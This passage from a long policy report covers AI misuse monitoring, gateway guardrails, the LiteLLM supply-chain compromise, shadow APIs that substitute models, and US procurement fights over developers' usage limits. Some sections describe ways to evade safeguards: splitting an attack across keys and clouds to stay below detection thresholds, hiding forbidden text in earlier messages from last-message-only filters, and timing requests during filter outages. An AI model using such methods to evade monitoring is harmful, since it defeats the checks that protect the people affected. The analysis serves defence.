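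Whoever controls the storage account can also delete the record. That could be a customer who is misusing the model, or a thief who has stolen an administrator's password as well as a key. The Stack reported that customers will store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer deletes its text after three days, the software cannot connect events a week apart.

An honest customer who is too busy to read alerts promptly is probably the more common problem. Anthropic's announcement sets no deadline for opening a Safety Case. Without one, a thief could keep using a stolen key until the customer read the alert. Under PSP, OpenAI could at least restrict the account after a severe alert. AWS could extend its 24-hour rule for ordinary abuse reports to Safety Cases on its own platform.

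Integrators add another step to the response to misuse. Cognition said EFS would keep its customers' data and identities on Cognition's side. If a thief misuses an account at one of those customers, the Safety Case presumably goes to Cognition, which then has to identify the customer and persuade it to act.

### Attacks spread over several customers and clouds

Both developers warn of misuse that spans several accounts, but both systems keep each customer's evidence separate. Software that analyses one bank's storage at a time can link sessions within a bank, but not between banks.

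Suppose the detection software needs 12 related steps before it creates a case, and an attack takes 30. An attacker using one stolen key triggers a case less than halfway through. If the attacker splits the steps evenly among keys stolen from three companies, one on Bedrock, one on Google Cloud and one on Anthropic's platform, each operator sees only 10 steps and none creates a case. Each company's record looks like a small amount of odd but harmless work.

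The operation against 50 organisations does not show how common this is, because the 50 were targets, and an attacker can reach that many from a single account. EFS would have a reasonable chance of catching an attack run from one account, since all the evidence would be in one place.

OpenAI can link activity across customers on its own API somewhat more easily, because it receives the category and severity of every alert. If ten companies had severe cyber alerts in the same week, its staff could suspect a common cause. They could not confirm it without the text, and they would receive no alerts if each company's share of the attack stayed below the alert threshold.

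The operators could share more without sharing whole conversations. Security teams already exchange "indicators", such as the address of a server that an attacker controls. Detection software could extract indicators from suspicious conversations and compare them across customers, perhaps in scrambled form. But an indicator can reveal a client's name or the target of a confidential investigation. Simple scrambling gives little protection if someone can guess the original and scramble the guess to check for a match. Neither announcement includes this kind of sharing.

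Anthropic came closest to solving the problem for Claude with the arrangement that Bedrock customers disliked in June, under which AWS could share their text with Anthropic. If Anthropic had text from every cloud, it could have searched for the whole attack. Even then, an attacker could have split the work between Claude and an OpenAI model.

### Who could report an incident

Under either system, only the customer could write a full incident report, because only the customer can read the text and identify the people involved. OpenAI also places some legal responsibility on customers with zero retention, who must make sure their users follow OpenAI's policies and must comply with any legal reporting duties they have.

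But the customer has the most reason to stay quiet, since a report may reveal that it lost control of a key or ignored an alert. It would also need better records than these systems were built to provide. Gogia warned that PSP detects abuse and is not the customer's forensic record. A bank that expects to explain an incident to a regulator should keep its own logs of who used which key, for longer than the monitoring requires.

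OpenAI could report only that it had received an alert of a certain type and severity. It would not know whether the attack had succeeded or whether anyone was harmed. If a statute sets a deadline for developers to report serious incidents, OpenAI might have to get the facts from the customer before that deadline. Anthropic, AWS and Google would face the same difficulty under EFS, since their employees cannot read the text.

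Child sexual abuse material is an exception. American law requires OpenAI to report apparent cases, so even for customers with zero retention, OpenAI keeps the images its classifier flags and has people review them. It can then file a report itself, whatever the customer does.

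## Gateways and unofficial resellers

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards covers only Claude, and Private Safety Processing covers only OpenAI's models. A company that uses both, and perhaps Gemini, needs another way to apply its own rules to all of them. A gateway can do this because every request passes through it before reaching any developer. But it also adds another place where requests can fail or secrets can leak. Some unofficial resellers don't deliver the model they advertise.

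### One set of rules for several developers' models

OpenRouter runs a commercial gateway that gives customers one interface and one bill for models from many developers. An administrator can write a set of rules, called a guardrail, and assign it to particular staff or API keys. The rules can cap spending, list the permitted models, require zero data retention, and redact or block text that matches a pattern.

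When several guardrails apply, OpenRouter enforces the strictest combination. If a hospital lets all staff use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the research team's key allows only Google and OpenAI, the researchers can use only models from the two providers on both lists. If one guardrail redacts patient numbers and another blocks requests that contain them, OpenRouter blocks the request. A guardrail has no effect until someone assigns it.

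A gateway can also call an outside filter. According to agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails*, that gateway can apply one Bedrock guardrail to models hosted by AWS, Google or Microsoft, or on the customer's own machines. The customer gets the same standard for every model, but the filter's errors also apply to every model. AWS also receives text that the customer may have meant only for Google.

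Gateways differ in how much of a conversation they check. By default, agentgateway checks the system prompt, messages and tool results in each request, but not the instructions the model gave to the tools. The gateway in Databricks' data platform checks only the most recent message. Someone who controls an app's requests could therefore avoid the check by putting forbidden text in an earlier message and ending with "please continue". OpenRouter applies customers' own patterns to user messages, so these patterns would probably miss patient data that arrives in a tool result, as the data in the Keio test did.

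A filter for violence or hatred does not detect personal data. *APIM Policy Patterns for AI Governance* (Thornton, 2026) shows how to add a separate check to Microsoft's gateway that rejects any prompt containing 13 to 19 digits in a row, because they could be a payment card number. Thornton warns that such a pattern finds only possible card numbers, and recommends a dedicated detection service for names, addresses and health information.

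### Before, during and after the model call

Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes the usual order of checks. The gateway first sends the request to Microsoft's filter. If the filter rejects it, the user gets an error and the model never receives the request. Otherwise the gateway calls the model, sends the answer to the filter for a second check, and forwards it to the user if it passes.

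A gateway can save time by checking the prompt while the model works on it. Hadrian, a small gateway product, offers this as "concurrent" mode. If the check takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes two, the user waits two seconds instead of 2.3. If the prompt fails the check, Hadrian cancels the call. But the developer has already received the prompt, so this mode is unsuitable for keeping patients' names inside a hospital.

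The gateway's operator can also set different thresholds for prompts and answers. A clinic might let patients describe self-harm but be stricter about what the model writes back. Default thresholds also vary between gateways that use the same classifier. In WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*, the default threshold for self-harm is level 3 on a scale from 0 to 7, at the top of the "low" band. Azure's own filter blocks only medium and high by default. Moving an app behind WSO2's gateway could therefore produce more of the false positives that Müller complained about, even if the model and classifier stay the same.

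#### Streamed answers

Checking an answer is harder when the app streams it, because the user starts reading before the model has finished writing. Suppose a model writes 1,200 characters at 200 characters a second, each filter check takes 0.3 seconds, and the sentence that breaks the rules runs from character 900 to 1,000.

| Method | When the user sees the first text | What the user sees of the forbidden sentence |
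|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer, then check it | After 6.3 seconds | Nothing |
| Hold and check blocks of 256 characters | After about 1.6 seconds | Nothing, if the filter recognises it within its block |
| Show text at once and check the same blocks alongside | Immediately | All of it |

With the third method, the filter returns its result 5.4 seconds into the answer, when the user has already seen 1,084 characters. The second method is a compromise, but it can fail if a forbidden sentence is split across two blocks. The user may then see the first half before the filter checks the second, and each half may look harmless by itself. Larger blocks give the filter more context but make the user wait longer.

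All three methods appear in real products, sometimes from the same company. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, Azure's filter around its OpenAI models holds and checks blocks of text by default, but customers can choose asynchronous filtering, in which warnings arrive late. MuleSoft, whose software connects companies' systems, collects 256 characters by default before it checks an AI agent's streamed response, and customers can choose any number from 1 to 8,192. In June 2026, however, another MuleSoft policy, for ordinary model traffic, let streamed answers through unchecked even with response moderation turned on. Cloudflare doesn't support streaming with its gateway's guardrails.

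An app has to recognise when the gateway has cut an answer short, as with Azure's own filter. According to the *llm content safety policy*, Microsoft's gateway stops forwarding streamed text when it detects a violation, but it does not return the 403 ("forbidden") error it would otherwise use. OpenRouter also keeps the success code (200) if something goes wrong mid-stream, because it has already sent that code, but it adds an error message to the stream.

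### When the filter is down

A gateway that depends on an outside filter needs a rule for when the filter doesn't respond. It can "fail closed" and reject the requests it cannot check, or "fail open" and let them through.

OpenAI runs a moderation service that other companies can call from their own software. In November 2025 it returned more errors than usual for about 36 hours, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025). OpenAI classed this as a partial outage and did not publish the error rate. If a tenth of filter calls had failed in the earlier example of a million requests, failing closed (rejecting every request the filter couldn't check) would have blocked about 99,990 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, eight of which the filter would normally have caught.

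On those numbers, failing open looks sensible for an office assistant if attackers spread their requests evenly over time. But someone who notices that the filter is down can send everything during the outage, and an attacker might be able to cause timeouts deliberately.

Several gateways fail closed unless the customer chooses otherwise, meaning they block requests when the safety filter is unavailable. MuleSoft's agent policy waits five seconds for the filter by default, then returns a 503 ("service unavailable") error. WSO2 also returns an error by default. NanoGPT, a pay-as-you-go gateway, returns a 503 error without sending the prompt to the model or charging the customer. Microsoft's filter around OpenAI's models on Azure fails open, letting requests through unfiltered. A company that adds a gateway in front of Azure could therefore have two filters that respond to an outage in opposite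 ways.

TrueFoundry, another gateway company, offers three filter modes. "Audit" records what the filter would have blocked but lets it through. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks harmful requests but lets requests through if the filter fails, while "Enforce" also blocks requests when the filter fails. TrueFoundry advises customers to start with "Audit" and move to "Enforce" only when they need strict compliance. This is reasonable for most office software, but a chat service for children should probably start with "Enforce". A list of patterns stored in the gateway itself can provide some protection in either case, because it keeps working when the outside filter fails.

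### What developers require of OpenRouter

In October 2024 OpenRouter offered two versions of Claude 2.0. OpenRouter moderated the standard version. According to its page *Claude v2.0 (self-moderated)*, Anthropic moderated the other, which the two companies had set up together. The name is confusing because "self" refers to Anthropic, not OpenRouter. OpenRouter described the self-moderated version as faster and said that any request that passed moderation would get the same result from either version.

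Providers required at least some of OpenRouter's moderation. GitHub user rbiswasfc's copy of its manual, *OpenRouter* (2025), refers to "content moderation required by all providers". OpenRouter uses "provider" for whichever company serves the model, which may be the developer or a cloud platform.

In July 2026 OpenRouter still marked models as moderated or not. According to OpenRouter's *TopProviderInfo*, the label shows whether the main provider "moderates content". When moderation blocks a prompt, the customer receives a 403 error with the reasons, up to 100 characters of the offending text, and the name of the provider that "requested moderation", according to OpenRouter's *Errors and Debugging*. If the customer's own guardrail blocked the prompt, the error gives other details, such as the matching pattern. These descriptions don't make clear whose classifier is used, because a provider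 that "requested moderation" may not be the one that moderates the content.

A customer can also have another model answer when a request is blocked. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* explains that the customer lists models in order of preference, and OpenRouter tries the next one if moderation stops the request to the first. Its example goes from Claude Sonnet to MythoMax, a small model with downloadable weights. This is an exception to the rule that the strictest company in a chain prevails, because the request needs to satisfy only one of several developers.

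OpenRouter switches to another model when a filter blocks a prompt only if the customer has supplied a list of replacements. This helps a doctor whose note was wrongly blocked, but it works just as well for someone with a harmful request. Anthropic also switched models when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a prompt, though it chose the replacement itself. An employer can use a guardrail to limit the permitted models and prevent its staff from finding a more lenient one.

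Developers' retention rules also apply through the gateway. Since 18 October 2026, Google has required "Safety Retention" for its models on Vertex, its cloud AI platform, according to OpenRouter. If Google's classifiers flag a prompt, Google may keep it for up to 90 days, three times as long as AWS keeps flagged traffic to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. Customers on OpenRouter's enterprise plan who enforce zero retention for Google's models lose access to the Vertex versions unless they accept the rule. Elsewhere, OpenRouter defines Safety Retention more broadly, as permission to keep text from any request to prevent abuse, so a customer comparing companies by that label alone could think Google keeps more than it does.

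### The LiteLLM compromise

A gateway usually holds the access keys to every model its customer uses, which makes it an attractive target. The gateway software in the Keio test was LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's maintainers ran on their code and that attackers had already compromised. According to the official advisory, reproduced by Openwall (2026), this exposed a token for LiteLLM. The attackers then uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process.

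In the first version, 1.82.7, the attackers hid the malicious code in the gateway component, so it ran only when a program loaded that component. In the second, 1.82.8, they put it in a type of file that Python runs automatically. Willison (2026) explained in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing that version was enough to trigger the theft. The code searched the machine for passwords and access keys, including those for AWS, Google Cloud and Azure, and sent them to a web address made to look like LiteLLM's own. It could also install a backdoor and spread to Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines on which many companies run their software.

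FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the malware and first reported it to PyPI. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the discovery came at 11:48 UTC, after a flaw in the malware made it copy itself until it crashed FutureSearch's system. Without that flaw, the malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. FutureSearch (2026) also reported that hundreds of bots flooded the public discussion of the problem and that someone then used the owner's account to close it.

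Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives a figure of about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, which would mean PyPI had blocked them before FutureSearch found the malware. Integrity360 puts the block at 13:38, three hours after the first upload. The longer estimate fits the other evidence better, and LiteLLM itself told anyone who had installed the software before 16:00 to check their systems.

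Customers who used LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made package of the gateway) or its cloud service were safe. The image specified exact versions of its components, so it did not install the new ones. Companies that let their software install the latest version automatically were at risk, including some that had never chosen LiteLLM but used other AI tools that install it as a component. LiteLLM told affected users to treat every credential on the machine as stolen and replace it. It hired Google's security firm, Mandiant, to investigate, paused releases, and issued a clean version on 30 March from a rebuilt release system.

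The malware's known purpose was to steal credentials rather than read prompts. But a thief with a customer's model key can also call OpenAI or Anthropic directly, bypassing the gateway's safety filters and log. The model developer's safeguards still apply, though the activity appears under the customer's name.

### Services that sell access under a model's name

OpenRouter tells customers which company serves each request, but other sellers do not. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", which they define as services that sell access to well-known models through the seller's own accounts, bypass the developers' regional restrictions and do not disclose where requests go. This definition excludes OpenRouter and the large cloud providers.

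Much of the demand comes from places such as China, where OpenAI does not offer direct access, and from researchers who find official prices too high. Zhang and colleagues began with papers accepted at two major AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API, 21 used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the web addresses of these APIs and eventually found 17 services in the code behind 187 papers. They could not properly identify the operators of fifteen services. Eleven services ran on open-source gateway software for managing keys and reselling access, or on versions of it.

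Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on each of three services. They used a fingerprinting tool that sends a model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model. In a trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so about one of the 11 mismatches would be a false alarm.

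The 46% is not a fraud rate, however. The closest match was a weaker model or one with its reasoning turned off in six of the 11 cases, a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered in four, and an older version of the same model in one. Two services' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small is very unlikely to score so well. The services were probably running something other than the official GPT-5, but the tool may have misidentified which model it was.

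The right model can also perform worse through a reseller. On all three services, Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model's fingerprint but answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Price did not predict how far a service's accuracy fell short.

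Safety tests gave misleading results as well. The researchers disguised harmful requests by writing them backwards and scored how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. Gemini scored 0.90 through Google but about 0.67 through the shadow services. The weaker versions may have been worse at reading reversed text. A researcher who tested Gemini only through a shadow service would conclude that it was safer than it is. In another test, GPT-5-mini's score rose only slightly on one service, from 0.02 to 0.04.

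Ordinary users can no longer tell from the advertised model name which safeguards apply. If a request for GPT-5 goes to another company's model, none of OpenAI's training or classifiers apply. An unidentified seller can also read the text in transit.

Developers have responded mainly through their terms, which prohibit reselling API keys. Anthropic also bars sales in regions it does not support, and OpenAI warns that resale from unsupported countries may lead to suspension. Zhang and colleagues sent their findings to the developers and received only a partial acknowledgement. They suggest that developers give buyers a simple way to check whether a service is running the real model, and offer academics lower prices. Four of the 17 services have closed, but the researchers do not attribute the closures to the developers. Some other sellers now display "model verification passed" badges, which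 prove little because a seller can change the model after the test.

### What the developer knows about the end user

When a gateway forwards traffic under a single account, the model developer sees the gateway's key but not who sent each request. Coder, which sells software for programming teams, has this problem with its AI Bridge gateway. According to a proposal on its GitHub page, all of a company's requests appear to come from one key, even though the gateway can identify which employee sent each one. The proposal recommends passing a user identifier in fields that Anthropic and OpenAI already provide.

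According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, customers can attach a stable identifier for each end user. When a provider requires one, OpenRouter sends a scrambled form of the identifier, never the original. If a customer attaches no identifiers, all of its requests share one identity.

Separate user identifiers make it easier to spot someone who tries hundreds of variations of a harmful prompt. Suppose 5,000 people share an account and send 100,000 harmless requests a day. A filter with a 2% false-positive rate flags 2,000 of them. An attacker's 297 flagged attempts raise the total to about 2,300, an increase that a busy day could also produce. With separate identifiers, the average user has 0.4 flags and the attacker has 297, so the developer could block one person instead of suspending all 5,000.

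A scrambled identifier doesn't reveal a name, an employer or a nationality, so it would not have helped Anthropic apply the June order on foreign users of Fable 5. The same person probably has a different identifier at another gateway. Identifiers also depend on the customer's honesty, because a customer can hide an attacker by assigning a new identifier to every request. The operator of a shadow API has a reason to do this if its users are in countries that the developer does not serve.

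## US government purchasing terms against developers' usage policies

Microsoft and AWS mostly add restrictions to those a model's developer has set, but US government agencies have sometimes wanted fewer. In 2026 the Department of Defense blacklisted Anthropic after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, proposed a clause that would have overridden such limits. Both moves pressured contractors that buy from a developer and sell to the government.

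### The two uses that Anthropic ruled out

Claude reached the US military largely through other companies. By late 2024 Anthropic had partnered with AWS and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works closely with the Defense Department. Both already offered services with FedRAMP authorisation, the federal security approval for cloud products. Palantir later used Claude in Maven Smart System, its software for military intelligence and targeting. Anthropic also signed a $200 million contract directly with the department in July 2025.

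Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in early 2026 over the terms of use for Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. These positions conflict only over uses that are legal but that Anthropic would forbid. For example, an agency might break no law by buying people's location records from data brokers and having a model search them in bulk, but Anthropic could regard this as mass surveillance.

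Supplying the model through Palantir also made it hard for Anthropic to know how the military was using it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg in June that the company did not know whether Claude had been used in a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. He added that such a use would not have exceeded Anthropic's limits.

### The blacklisting and two court rulings

The Pentagon ended Anthropic's contract and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation restricted the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it on Pentagon work. Palantir therefore had to remove Claude from Maven, although Anthropic had set the disputed limits and Palantir could not waive them. According to Press Rundown, contractors could still use Claude for other clients.

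The department had already arranged to offer Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, so it could simply have stopped buying Claude. That makes the designation look more like a punishment. But cancelling its own contract would not have removed Claude from software supplied by Palantir or any other contractor. To do that, the department needed either a ban that applied to contractors or a separate agreement with each of them.

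Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended one designation in March and struck it down on 27 August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

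On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about supply-chain security in federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national-security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the majority as finding "ample support" for the label.

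Both rulings can stand because they concern different legal powers, though the judges also disagreed about how dangerous Claude was to the military. One valid designation is enough to keep Claude out of the systems it covers. Anthropic said it was considering further review. The department said in September that it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", including in Maven. Even if a higher court overturned the designation, the department would not have to buy Claude again.

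Other parts of the government still wanted Anthropic's models. When the Commerce Department began to ease its June export order, federal agencies were among the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5.

### "Any lawful Government purpose"

GSA released its draft clause, 552.239-7001, on 6 March, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. The law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) noted that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic".

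GSA's draft clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have required a contractor to grant the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output or an analysis because of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies". The clause would have overridden any conflicting vendor terms.

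GSA did not define a discretionary policy, but the term most naturally means any limit that the law does not require. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) says the rule would affect filters and other guardrails that act while a model is in use. Microsoft's fixed safety prompt on Grok 4.1 Fast would probably have had to be removed, at least where it led Grok to refuse lawful requests. So would the classifiers that make Fable 5 refuse some questions about cybersecurity or biology. A filter against child sexual abuse material could have stayed, because producing such material is a crime.

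How the rule would have applied to refusals that come from a model's training is less clear. GSA added that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights, so a contractor whose model declined a lawful request could argue that it had complied with the clause. An agency could reply that the system had still refused because of a developer's policy, and that the contractor should supply a different model.

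An agency and a contractor could also agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so a supplier could try to negotiate away the default of "any lawful purpose". A large company whose product agencies badly wanted might have succeeded, but a small one would have had little bargaining power.

The draft also conflicted with misuse monitoring. It allowed people to read government data only where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to an incident, but Anthropic requires human review of some Fable 5 traffic, which Amazon's staff carry out on Bedrock. Reading a flagged prompt to check for misuse may not count as responding to an incident, so an agency might have needed an exemption from Anthropic's rule to use the model.

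### Answering for someone else's model

The contractor was also responsible for its "service provider's" compliance with the clause. GSA used this term for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI system, directly or indirectly, without being a party to the government contract. That would include a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic whose model a contractor resells.

Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have certified that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it had accepted the supplier's terms in a click-through agreement it could not negotiate. The option to revise terms for a single order did not cover this part of the clause.

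#### What the contractor had to report, and when

Within 72 hours of discovering a confirmed or suspected incident, the contractor or its service provider had to complete a form for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and notify the official in charge of the contract. It then had to provide daily updates until the incident was over. Both companies also had to preserve relevant logs for at least 90 days, three times as long as AWS normally keeps text from Fable 5. A contractor using Bedrock would have had to keep its own copy of the text or ask AWS to hold it longer.

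GSA took its definition of an incident from a 2014 law on federal information security. The definition covers events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a computer system, as well as breaches of the law or of security policies. A stolen access key clearly qualifies, but a wrong drug dose in a patient summary probably does not, even if it harms the patient, because it involves no breach of security.

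The contractor had seven calendar days to tell the agency after identifying a change to the model that materially weakened its safety guardrails, increased bias or made its outputs worse. But a small contractor might not notice if a developer's update made dose errors more common, since a developer may change a model or its classifiers without telling every company that resells them.

The draft was also unclear about whose discovery of a breach started the 72-hour deadline. If a cloud platform found a breach on Monday and told the contractor on Friday, the contractor could either have missed the deadline or have until the following Monday.

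### From draft to rule

GSA finalised the clause after changing much of it. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a comment on the March version by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warned that the draft would undermine its own objectives and President Trump's wider AI policy. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and invited comments until 3 August.

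The June draft no longer gave the government a licence for any lawful purpose. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it limited the licence to each contract's purposes and scope, and to the features the vendor sells commercially. An agency that bought a product with a standard filter would therefore seem to have accepted the filter too.

In late September GSA issued the final clause as a "class deviation", a policy that applies before formal rulemaking and stays in force until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause would take effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it immediately and could also amend existing contracts.

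| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Any contract for AI capabilities | When a language model processes government data, with some exceptions | When the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles its data |
| Companies behind the contractor | Contractor answers for all of them | Separate duties for four roles, including developer and integrator | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data; contractor must use "best efforts" to vet them |
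| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Contractor's liability for removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, no cap, but only for breaking the rules on truthfulness and political neutrality | The same, but capped and only after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the order |

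Will's account of the final changes does not mention a return to the "any lawful" licence. But the clause still takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A dispute like Anthropic's could therefore still arise if an agency's order included a use that the developer prohibits.

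The clause still requires the seven-day notice for weakened guardrails. The contractor also has 72 hours to notify the contracting officer of any material violation of the clause, including those that are not security incidents, such as a subcontractor training a model on government data without permission.

The final definition of a subcontractor includes only companies that process, transmit or handle government data, so whether it covers a developer depends on how each cloud runs the model. On Bedrock, AWS runs Claude in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, so Anthropic would probably not be a subcontractor. In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic operates Claude itself, so it probably would be. A contractor that moved from Foundry to Bedrock might therefore no longer have to impose the clause on Anthropic.

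### A reseller that has promised both

Suppose a reseller has a $2 million order from an agency for an AI model, on the terms of the March draft. The reseller also has a standard contract with the model's developer, whose usage policy forbids mass surveillance, and earns another $18 million a year selling the model to businesses. The agency now wants to run bulk location records through the model, and its lawyers have concluded that this is legal.

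If the reseller lets the requests through, it breaks its contract with the developer, which may close the reseller's account. The agency would then lose the model anyway, as would the business customers, putting all $20 million at risk. If the reseller blocks the requests, it breaches the agency's clause and risks the $2 million order. On these figures, the reseller should side with the developer. A reseller that earned most of its money from defence contracts would probably side with the government.

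The precedence rule settles which terms prevail between the agency and the reseller, but the developer never signed that contract and can still enforce its own terms against the reseller. The reseller may not be able to choose which terms to follow. If the developer's classifier blocks the agency's requests, the reseller breaches the agency's clause without having done anything.

Assuming GSA kept June's narrower licence, the outcome under the final clause would depend largely on how the agency had described the work. If the order was for summarising benefit claims, the location search is outside its scope and the reseller can decline it. If it was for location searches, the reseller agreed to provide something its supplier had already forbidden. Under the 25% cap, any liability for removing the system would be at most $500,000, but the reseller could still lose the order.

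The reseller would do best to resolve this conflict before signing. It could ask the developer for a written exception, or persuade the agency to list the developer's prohibited uses as exclusions from the order. It could offer a second model for work that the first developer forbids, much as OpenRouter's customers can name a fallback. It could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where no developer can switch it off. But a Chinese model might not be acceptable, because GSA's exemption from passing on its foreign-control requirements covers fully open models, not those with only their weights published.

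### What each side argued

The government's best argument is that limits on weapons and surveillance should come from Congress and the courts, which set the legal limits, rather than from a company that can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes. A commander also needs to know that a model won't refuse a lawful request during an operation. In April, the Washington appeals court declined to suspend the designation, saying that a suspension would force the military to keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor of critical AI services" during a conflict.

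But an agency's own lawyers are usually the first to judge what is lawful, and if the programme is secret, a court may not review their judgement for years. The need for a dependable supplier also justifies choosing a different model more than it justifies declaring Anthropic a security risk.

A developer can reply that it knows where its model fails and shouldn't have to supply the model for uses it considers unsafe. It can also argue that surveillance laws were written when nobody could analyse so much data so cheaply. But the developer's limits are difficult to enforce. A limit in a contract with Palantir has little effect if Anthropic cannot find out what Palantir's customer did.

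Nvidia, which makes chips and publishes open-weight models, objected on different grounds. Its comment on the June draft said the clause would impose duties on developers who might never receive any government data. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," wrote Bruce Andrews, its chief external affairs officer. The publisher of a free model may have no contract with anyone in the chain, so a contractor would have no way to pass the duties on to it. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, also called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, though it welcomed the narrower licence. GSA accepted much of this when it limited the duties to subcontractors that handle the data.

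Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule, saying that holding a platform to these standards for models it doesn't control rested on "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, similarly said that contractors cannot generally guarantee that a model is neutral, stop a commercial provider's staff from reviewing content, or make the provider disclose the model's intermediate steps.

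Palantir's and Nvidia's complaints are both reasonable, but if GSA had accepted both in full, an agency might have had nobody to hold responsible when a model failed. The prime contractor is the natural choice because it picked the model, signed the contract and receives the government's money. GSA kept the prime contractor responsible for implementing the clause but lets it show compliance with subcontractors' written assurances and a record of its own checks. This is fairer to the 200-person company than the March draft, though the company's supplier may still refuse to give assurances.

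Contractors also have to guess how the government will judge a model. GSA dropped most of its wording on "unbiased AI principles", to the relief of several commenters, but kept the right to run automated tests for bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, did not know exactly what that phrase meant. A reseller whose filter adds a warning to answers about a contested subject can't tell whether the warning will count against it.

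## Contracts, responsibility tables and civil liability

GSA could write its own terms for AI suppliers, but most customers accept the seller's. If no statute determines who is responsible for a stolen key or a failed filter, the contract usually does. The large cloud companies' standard terms place most of the responsibility on the customer.

### What the standard terms require

AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, authorised or not, unless AWS caused it by breaking the agreement. Customers must immediately suspend any end user they know to be breaking the rules. They must also defend AWS against third-party claims about activity under their accounts, which, read literally, includes claims about what a thief does with a stolen key. Apart from its own duties to defend customers, AWS owes a customer at most what that customer paid for the service in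 the previous 12 months.

Google Cloud (2025) likewise holds customers responsible for their keys and any use of their accounts, and requires them to report unauthorised use promptly. Customers have 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable use policy after Google asks them to, but Google may suspend the service immediately if it suspects an intruder. Microsoft's data protection addendum also requires customers to promptly report possible misuse of their accounts or credentials.

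OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) add duties that arise because one gateway offers models from many developers. Customers must read each model's terms and make their own users follow them, and they accept any changes to those terms by continuing to use the model. If a developer asks OpenRouter to cut off a customer, the customer must settle the matter with the developer, even if the two have never dealt with each other.

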